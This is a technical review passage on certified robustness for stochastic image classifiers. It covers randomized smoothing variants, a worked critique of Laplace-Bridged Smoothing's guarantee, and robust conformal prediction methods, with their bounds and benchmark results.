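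For decision robustness, the bound uses the worst output in each box and assumes the worst possible output for the rest of the posterior. If the boxes cover 90% of the posterior and the correct label's softmax probability is at least 0.8 throughout them, the average is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this bound has no sampling error, and it applies to the Bayesian network itself rather than a smoothed version.

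Wicker and colleagues also certified a network's uncertainty on a task with two kinds of traffic sign. They considered every image that differed from the original by at most 2/255 in each colour value. For a speed-limit sign, they proved that the network gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.81 on all these images. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither label's probability could reach 0.75, so no change of that size could make the network confident about it.

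The method is hard to scale to larger networks. Their traffic-sign network had 471,000 parameters and needed adversarial training before the bounds were useful. If the posterior gives each of those weights an independent Gaussian distribution, a single box that holds 90% of the posterior must extend about 5.2 standard deviations either way in every weight. Bounds that hold over such a wide box are loose unless the posterior is very narrow. If the posterior is instead a finite list of weight settings, each box can shrink to a point, and the method then certifies the listed networks one at a time.

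### Smoothing predictions with several possible outcomes

Stochastic networks can also predict quantities, such as the path of another car. Ordinary smoothing has a different problem here because it averages the predictions over noisy copies of the input. If a car turning left across traffic might either go at once or wait, averaging can blend the two into a path that no driver would take.

Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, published in August, average within groups of similar outcomes instead:

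1. Run the predictor on N noisy copies of the input, with a fresh draw of its internal randomness each time.
2. Divide the outputs into clusters, for example one for "go" and one for "wait".
3. Within each cluster, drop a fixed share of the lowest and highest values of every output coordinate and average the rest.
4. Return one of the cluster averages at random, with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the outputs.

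A separate box encloses most of each cluster. For every perturbation up to size r, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed output falls inside one of the boxes. The output remains random, so this guarantee is weaker than Cohen's guarantee of a constant label.

The proof starts from the usual bound for a single raw output. If the output falls in a box with probability p at x, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after a perturbation of size r. The probability p accounts for randomness in both the weights and the input, but σ is the standard deviation of the input noise alone. A trimmed average must lie in the box if the number of outputs outside the box is at most the number trimmed from each end, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this condition.

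With a single cluster, 30 samples and a box that holds 85% of the raw outputs, a perturbation of half the noise level can lower the 85% to 70%. The theorem then guarantees the following probabilities that the smoothed output lies in the box (leaving out the allowance for estimating the 85%):

| Share trimmed at each end | No perturbation | Perturbation of σ/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | below 0.01% |
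| 20% | 85% | 17% |
| 40% | above 99.9% | 92% |

Without trimming, the proof has to assume that a single stray output could pull the average out of the box.

Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes more conservative as clusters are added. If the same outputs are split into two equal clusters, each box holds 42.5% of the total. After the same perturbation, the theorem allows each share to fall to 24.5%, or 49% for both together. But the two shares cannot both fall that far, because the boxes together held 85% and must keep at least 70%. Including this joint limit in the calculation might make the bound less conservative.

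The clusters and boxes must also stay the same for every input within the radius. The published algorithm builds them from outputs around the input it receives. Rebuilding them for an attacked input would lose the guarantee for the same reason that choosing a new temperature would. Figueiredo and colleagues state this condition and leave clusters that vary with the input to future work.

In tests of the method on recordings from a driving simulator, a simulated car went ahead if the smoothed prediction gave a probability above 95% that the other car would wait. Across 200 situations, both cars went in 2.5% of cases with clustered smoothing, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with trimmed averaging without clusters. Clustered smoothing did better because it kept both possible outcomes in the prediction, so the probability that the other car would wait exceeded 95% less often. A car using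 it also waits more often when the road is free, which this measure does not penalise.

The paper also reports that clustering reduced the distance between the smoothed predictions and the "ground truth" by 27%, from 5.18 to 3.80. Compared with plain averaging, the better baseline at 4.70, the reduction is 19%. The "ground truth" is the base predictor's own output on noisy copies, not the paths that drivers took. Returning one raw noisy prediction would therefore score zero, the best possible result, so the distance measures how much of the original spread survives smoothing, not whether the predictions are accurate.

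In the second test, a controller steered a quadrotor past obstacles that it could avoid on either side. In the run that the paper illustrates, 36 of 100 flights crashed with the original controller, 41 with trimmed averaging and 10 with clustered smoothing, which is 76% fewer than with trimmed averaging. The abstract's figure of 90% is presumably an average over many such runs. The guarantee covers each command to the quadrotor but not the whole flight, so the crash rates are only experimental evidence.

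### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Clustered smoothing still runs the network on many noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, proposes to calculate the effect of the noise instead. The method, LBS for short, splits the network into a last layer with weights W and the earlier layers, which turn an input x into features φ(x). It then works as follows:

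1. Run the network once on the clean input and compute the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input. Treat the features as linear under noise, φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε.
2. Use a last-layer Laplace approximation to give W a Gaussian distribution around its trained value.
3. Approximate the logits by a Gaussian. Its mean μ is the logits on the clean input, and its covariance Σ combines the uncertainty of W with the input noise passed on through J.
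4. Replace the softmax of these random logits with a Dirichlet distribution, using a formula known as the Laplace bridge. For K labels, the parameters are α_k = (1/Σ_kk) · (1 − 2/K + (e^{μ_k}/K²) · Σⱼ e^{−μⱼ}), where the last sum runs over all labels.
5. Draw 100,000 probability vectors from the Dirichlet and count how often the leading label has the highest probability.
6. Convert the count into a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A, and report R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

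Steps 5 and 6 look like Cohen's procedure, but the draws are short lists of numbers and take almost no computation. The table shows the reported certified accuracy, in per cent, at σ = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-110, and the ImageNet network is a ViT-B/16 vision transformer.

| Data | Method | Noise-augmented training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
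| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | No | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary smoothing | Yes | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LBS | No | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary smoothing | No | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 123.5 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary smoothing | Yes | 56.5 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 123.5 |
| ImageNet | LBS | No | 67.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 10.8 |

On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, LBS reduced the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 691 seconds to 1.4. The paper claims that LBS preserves the formal guarantee of smoothing without needing noise-augmented training. That would be a major advance, because in the paper's own comparison, no other method tested without such training certifies any CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0. Of the seven methods tested with it, six certify between 20% and 30% of images, and Hong and colleagues' asymmetric noise certifies 74%.

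### Whether the guarantee survives

The claim does not hold up. (The analysis that follows is an independent check. No published review or reply seems to have raised these points.)

The first problem is that the two rows of the table cannot describe the same smoothed classifier. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of at least Φ(2) ≈ 97.7%. If LBS is right, the network gives the correct label to at least that share of noisy copies for three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images. Running the network on 100,000 real noisy copies of each image would then show an overwhelming majority for the correct label and easily certify those images. Ordinary smoothing does this on a network also trained without noise, but certifies only 8.4% of images at radius 0.

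LBS never runs the network on a noisy copy of the input. Its confidence bound covers only the error from drawing finitely many samples from the Dirichlet. Even infinitely many samples would give the exact p_A only for the Dirichlet, without measuring how far the Dirichlet is from the network.

A better bound could not close this gap, because the method uses too little information about the network. Suppose someone changes the network to return B on every input farther than 1 from x and from every training image. The features, the derivatives at x and the Laplace approximation stay the same, so LBS reports the same label and radius. But noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7 on CIFAR-10, so virtually every noisy copy gets the label B. The paper derives its linear approximation for small noise, although 27.7 is half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

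The paper's theorem about approximation error compares the wrong things. It bounds the divergence between the softmax of the Gaussian logits and the Dirichlet, which are both approximations, so it leaves out the error of treating the network as linear. The bound also contains an unknown constant, holds only when the logits vary little, and is not used to calculate the radius.

The theorem's proof also does not cover the Dirichlet that the algorithm uses. The proof picks parameters that match the mean and covariance of the softmax probabilities, which a Dirichlet generally cannot do with more than two labels. The algorithm instead uses the formula in step 4, which can give very different results. Suppose ten labels have equal variances and one logit is 3 higher than the others. The softmax gives that label a probability of 0.69, which is the mean that the proof assumes. The Dirichlet from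 the formula gives it a mean of 0.25.

The radius can be wrong even for a linear network. Consider an example with ten labels and no uncertainty about the weights, where label A has a logit of 10 and the others have logits of 0. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives every logit an independent standard deviation of 10. A then has the highest logit in 34% of noisy copies and each other label in about 7%, and the smoothed classifier changes its label at a distance of 0.35. The formula in step 4 gives A a parameter of 19.8 and each other label one of 0.009, so A has the highest probability in practically every draw and LBS certifies a radius of about 1.9. This happens because the exponential of A's logit in the formula outweighs the variance that was supposed to represent the noise.

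This may also explain the figure of 85.4%. The Gaussian in step 3 is centred at the logits for the clean image, so when the variances are equal, the leading label is the one the network gives without noise. LBS then measures something close to ordinary accuracy. An attacker can change that label easily, as Carlini and Wagner did on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with perturbations averaging about 0.2.

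The result for noise-augmented training fits this explanation. LBS certified somewhat fewer images after such training, whereas ordinary smoothing certifies far more. The paper attributes the drop to a wider spread of logits, which makes the Dirichlet more conservative. But noise-augmented training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and a certificate does not measure a network's stability under noise if it gets worse as that stability improves.

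The paper does not report counting the network's votes on real noisy copies of the images that LBS certified, or attacking those images within their supposed radii. Either of these simple experiments would have exposed the problem. The paper also gives no results without the uncertainty of the last-layer weights, so it provides no evidence that the Bayesian part helps, even if LBS is treated only as a fast heuristic.

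Sampling can be replaced without losing the guarantee. In *RRISE*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the outcome of certification, then calibrate its radius against the actual smoothed classifier. They claim to prove that whenever the calibrated radius is positive, the smoothed classifier returns the same label as the second network and keeps it throughout that radius. One pass replaces up to 10,000, but because of the initial sampling, the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 inputs. On image benchmarks, certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved with ordinary sampling.

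## Prediction sets that stay valid under attack

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning several labels, such as "cat or dog". Conformal prediction builds prediction sets that contain the true label with a stated probability, for example 90%. It works with any trained network, but its guarantee assumes that nobody has tampered with the input. Several methods use smoothing to extend the guarantee to attacked inputs, but they produce larger sets.

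### How conformal prediction works

The method needs a score for each pair of input and label, which should be high when the label fits the input. The softmax probability of the label is a common choice. The procedure is:

1. Collect n labelled images that the network did not train on, called the calibration set, and compute the score of each image's true label.
2. Sort these scores and take the k-th lowest as the threshold q, where k is the largest whole number for which k/(n + 1) does not exceed the permitted miss rate.
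3. For a new image, return every label with a score of at least q.

Suppose nine calibration images have true-label scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.71, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.30. For 90% coverage, the permitted miss rate is 10%, so k is 1 and the threshold is 0.30. If a new image comes from the same source as these nine, its true label's score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. The set misses the true label only if that score is the lowest of the ten, which happens one time in ten.

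If the network gives the new image scores of 0.50 for "cat", 0.22 for "dog" and 0.17 for "fox", the set contains only "cat". The argument for coverage uses only the order of the scores, so it also holds for an overconfident or inaccurate network, although a bad network produces larger sets.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new image with any calibration image would not change the probabilities. An attacker breaks this by altering only the new image. Pushing the true label's score below 0.30 on every new image would reduce coverage to zero. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier this way, and its coverage fell to nearly zero at very small radii. When they averaged the scores over noise, coverage fell much more slowly, even without a correction for attacks.

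### Lowering the threshold

Smoothing limits how far an attacker can push an averaged score. By the mean-only bound from confidence certificates, a true label with an average score s keeps, within a distance r, a score of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ).

For s = 0.6, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 gives −0.25, and Φ(−0.25) is about 0.40.

The repair applies this formula to the threshold. A true label that scores at least q on the clean image still scores at least

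q_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ)

after any attack of size r. Clean images clear q with a probability of at least 90%, so attacked images clear q_r with at least the same probability.

If the scores in the example are averages over noise, the threshold falls from 0.30 to 0.15 for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. The set then grows from "cat" to "cat, dog or fox". The defender does not know whether the image is clean, so clean images get the larger sets too, and their coverage rises above 90%.

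Gendler and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as randomly smoothed conformal prediction, or RSCP.

### The missing correction for sampling

RSCP treated the averages as exact, although they are estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that this invalidates the guarantee. Bounding the sampling error of every score is difficult because the threshold depends on the whole calibration set, so all the bounds must hold at once. If each of 10,000 bounds holds independently with probability 99.9%, all of them hold together with probability about 0.005%.

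Their corrected version, RSCP+, avoids most of these bounds by treating the sample average itself as the score. This is a random score, but conformal prediction allows random scores as long as calibration and test images get theirs in the same way. Only the new image then needs a correction, once for its clean version and once for its attacked version. With N noisy copies and an error probability β for each correction, the allowance is

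b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

and the threshold becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(q − b) − r/σ) − b.

For N = 256 and β = 0.001, the values in the main experiments, b is about 0.12. The threshold of 0.30 in the example then falls to about −0.04. Every label scores above that, so the set contains all of them. In tests with the same ratio of radius to noise as the example, RSCP+ with the original scores likewise returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

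They solved this by replacing each score with its rank among the scores of another 500 labelled images, then passing the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred near the threshold. The scores stay in the same order, so ordinary conformal prediction would give the same sets as before. But few scores now lie near the threshold, so lowering it admits fewer extra labels. The average set size on CIFAR-10 fell from 10 to 2.29 with 256 noisy copies, and to 1.82 with 4,096.

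On ImageNet, the transformation alone still gave all 1,000 labels with the plain softmax score. Adding the empirical Bernstein bound reduced this to 59.

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) bounds the scores with network verifiers, which calculate limits from the network's weights instead of by sampling. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that its prediction sets averaged about 4.45 labels on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.02, while their own smoothing method gave sets less than half as large. Verifiers work only on simpler networks, so part of this difference may come from the classifier.

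### One certificate for every image

Zargarbashi and colleagues tightened the bound in 2024 with CAS, which uses the distribution of the scores under noise instead of only their mean. CAS still needs many samples and a separate bound for each calibration image.

During calibration, BinCP, the 2025 method of Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, accepts a label if its score reaches a level τ on at least 60% of the noisy copies. It sets τ to the highest level at which it accepts enough of the true labels. At σ = 0.5, an attack with r = 0.25 can reduce a share of 60% to 40%, so at test time a label needs to reach τ on only 40% of the copies.

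Since the 60% is the same for every image, one calculation is enough for the whole system. The yes-or-no answers also allow the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound, which was more precise with 100 samples than the Bernstein bound was with 250 in a simulation with normally distributed scores. About 150 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image gave small prediction sets, where earlier methods typically used thousands.

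On ImageNet, CAS with 2,000 copies returned every label at 90% coverage, so part of the comparison uses 85% coverage instead. Without any correction for sampling error, CAS and BinCP gave similar sets, so BinCP's advantage on ImageNet comes mainly from losing less to sampling error rather than from a stronger bound.

BinCP's sets also become useless beyond a certain radius. At σ = 0.12 and r = 0.37, the required share falls from 60% to about 0.2%. Even a label that never reaches τ in 2,000 copies could have a true share of that size, so the method cannot exclude any label, and the reported set size is 10.

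### One noisy copy

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the number of network passes to one. The method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter coverage target.

The proof applies smoothing to the coverage instead of the score. Fix an image and a threshold, and let c be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the true label. Containing the true label is a yes-or-no property of the noisy copy, so an attack can reduce c to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ). The value of c differs between images, and only its average is known. But the bound is a convex function of c, so its average over all images is at least the bound at the average c. To keep 90% after an attack, it is therefore enough to aim for

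Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ)

on clean images. At σ = 0.5, this is 96.3% for r = 0.25 and 98.9% for r = 0.5, close to the 96.6% and 99.0% that they measured.

The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 and a guaranteed coverage of 90%. Each cell gives the average number of labels in a set, with measured coverage in brackets where the papers report it. The first column of results is for a radius of 0.125 for RSCP+ and 0.12 for the other methods.

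| Method | Passes per image | σ = 0.25, r ≈ 0.12 | σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 | σ = 0.5, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSCP+, original score | 256 | 10 | – | – |
| RSCP+, transformed score | 256 | 2.29 | – | – |
| CAS | 2,000 | 2.18 (96.0%) | 3.27 (97.4%) | 4.22 (98.7%) |
| BinCP | 2,000 | 1.95 (95.0%) | 2.84 (96.2%) | 3.52 (98.0%) |
| RCP1 | 1 | 2.65 (96.1%) | 3.74 (96.6%) | 5.30 (99.0%) |

With one pass per image, RCP1 produces sets about as large as BinCP's with roughly 70 to 110 passes, though BinCP produces smaller sets with more passes. The reduction in computation matters most for large networks. With a diffusion denoiser and a vision transformer, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took under three minutes with one pass per image and almost six hours with 128.

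At r = 0.75, RCP1 returned all ten labels because the experiment used only about 205 calibration images. The method needs a clean coverage of 99.7% at this radius, but even using the lowest of 205 scores as the threshold guarantees only 205/206, or 99.5%, so only the full label set is valid. About 370 images would have given a usable threshold, although Zargarbashi and colleagues write that the size of the calibration set does not affect the final performance.

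RCP1's guarantee is also weaker than BinCP's. Apart from sampling error, BinCP ensures that if the set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the set for the attacked image. RCP1 ensures this only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee. RCP1's set for a given image also varies more between runs than BinCP's.

The same idea works for errors other than a missing label. In a street-scene test, RCP1 had to mark regions that might contain pedestrians and miss at most 15% of pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians made up 1.6% of the pixels. The ordinary method marked 18.9% of the scene, and the version robust up to a radius of 0.06 marked 25.2%.

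### Better scores and better networks

A new score improves BinCP and RCP1 only if it orders labels and images better, because both methods just compare individual scores with a threshold. Stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores has no effect, so the transformation that made RSCP+ useful should not help them. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report slightly smaller sets at larger radii when they combine the transformation with BinCP, but the gain probably comes from ties among the coarse ranks or from chance.

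Two common scores order labels differently. One is the softmax probability. The other, adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked above the one being scored, which gives harder images larger sets. With RCP1 at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the average set had 3.70 labels with the softmax score and 3.89 with APS. At r = 0.5, the averages were 5.32 and 5.34. With BinCP, the averages differed by about 0.15 labels at both radii.

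The base classifier matters far more. The table shows the average BinCP set size on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.25 and 90% coverage when the training noise differs from the smoothing noise.

| Noise level in training | Smoothing σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.37 | 6.32 | 9.22 |
| 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 7.52 |
| 0.5 | 3.55 | 3.25 | 2.84 |

A network not trained on noise as strong as the smoothing noise needs up to three times as many labels for the same guarantee. The choice of score made much less difference in these experiments once the method handled sampling error well.

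Zargarbashi and colleagues also obtained smaller sets by replacing the ResNet with the stronger denoiser and vision transformer, which RCP1 makes computationally practical. Yan and colleagues trained networks directly for small robust sets by simulating calibration and prediction within each training batch. With the plain score, this training cut the average set size on CIFAR-100 from 26.1 labels to 18.3. On CIFAR-10, the average did not change with the plain score and rose from 2.69 to 2.82 with APS.

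None of these experiments used an ensemble's disagreement or a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty as the score.

### What a robust set guarantees

Unlike Cohen's certificate, a robust prediction set is calibrated on labelled images, so it comes with a statement about the true label, which is often what a user wants to know. Calibration also answers part of Cullen and colleagues' objection, since a classifier that returns one fixed label everywhere could not get small sets with high coverage.

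In exchange, the guarantee holds on average over inputs rather than for each one. Coverage of 90% could mean 100% on the easiest four fifths of images and 50% on the hardest fifth, so we cannot conclude that the set for a particular hard image has a 90% chance of containing the true label. The guarantee also requires the clean version of each image to come from the same source as the calibration images, whereas Cohen's certificate holds wherever an image comes from.

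The guarantee also does not limit which wrong labels enter the set. An attacker who cannot remove the true label may still be able to add wrong ones until the set is too large to use. This resembles forcing a classifier to reject an input.

Average set size can hide such failures. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare a method that returns 100 labels for every ImageNet image with one that returns a single label for half of the images and all 1,000 for the rest. The second is more useful despite its larger average, so they also report how many sets are small. For RCP1 with a ResNet on ImageNet at r = 0.06, sets had 14 labels on average, 14% had at most one label, and 63% had at most ten.

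### Proxy certificates

Guarantees that hold on average can also reduce the computation needed for fixed-label certificates. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes ProxC, which returns one label or abstains. Instead of computing the full smoothing certificate, ProxC checks whether the label's softmax score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold λ. The aim is that at most 5% of all inputs get approval for a label that an attack has changed.

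Calibration runs the full certificate once on 200 to 500 images, which need no labels. Only images that fail the certificate can lead to false approvals, so the method picks the lowest λ that approves few enough of them. To allow for attacks, it tightens the 5% limit to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 1.6% for r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. In use, the method chooses the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies and uses one more copy to decide on approval, so each image takes 51 passes instead of 2,000.

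The results below are percentages for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5. The last column gives the share of images that ProxC approved although they failed the full certificate.

| Radius | Certified by full smoothing | Certified and correct | Approved by ProxC | Approved and correct | Approved without certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 53.6 | 46.3 | 41.7 | 1.3 |
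| 0.5 | 54.7 | 47.6 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 45.5 | 41.1 | – | – | – |

ProxC gives no result at r = 0.75 because the limit falls to 0.08%, and the calculation always counts one extra error as a precaution, which is already 0.2% of 500 images. A second version runs the full certificate on every image that ProxC rejects. At r = 0.14, it approved 72.4% of images with an average of 829 passes. A third version, ProxC-A, needs only one pass because it takes the label and the approval from the same noisy copy, but this makes the label random.

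The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. At r = 0.5, where ProxC approves 29% of images, the guarantee alone would allow 17% of the approved labels to result from an attack.

The proof also has a gap, because calibration uses the score of the clean image's label, but after a successful attack, approval depends on the score of the wrong label. The following example is an independent check, not from the paper. Suppose half of all images fail the full certificate. On each of these, label A wins 55% of noisy copies with a score of 0.6, and label B wins 45% with a score of 0.99. At λ = 0.6 the test never approves A, so calibration counts no false approvals among these images. With σ = 0.5, an attack of size 0.25 can raise B's share to 65%. The vote then nearly always returns B, and the test approves it on about 65% of these images, which is almost a third of all inputs.

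Testing the highest score of any label during both calibration and use would close the gap. The paper mentions this rule as a simple example. When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked their own classifiers, false approvals stayed below 5%, so the networks they tested may not behave like the example.
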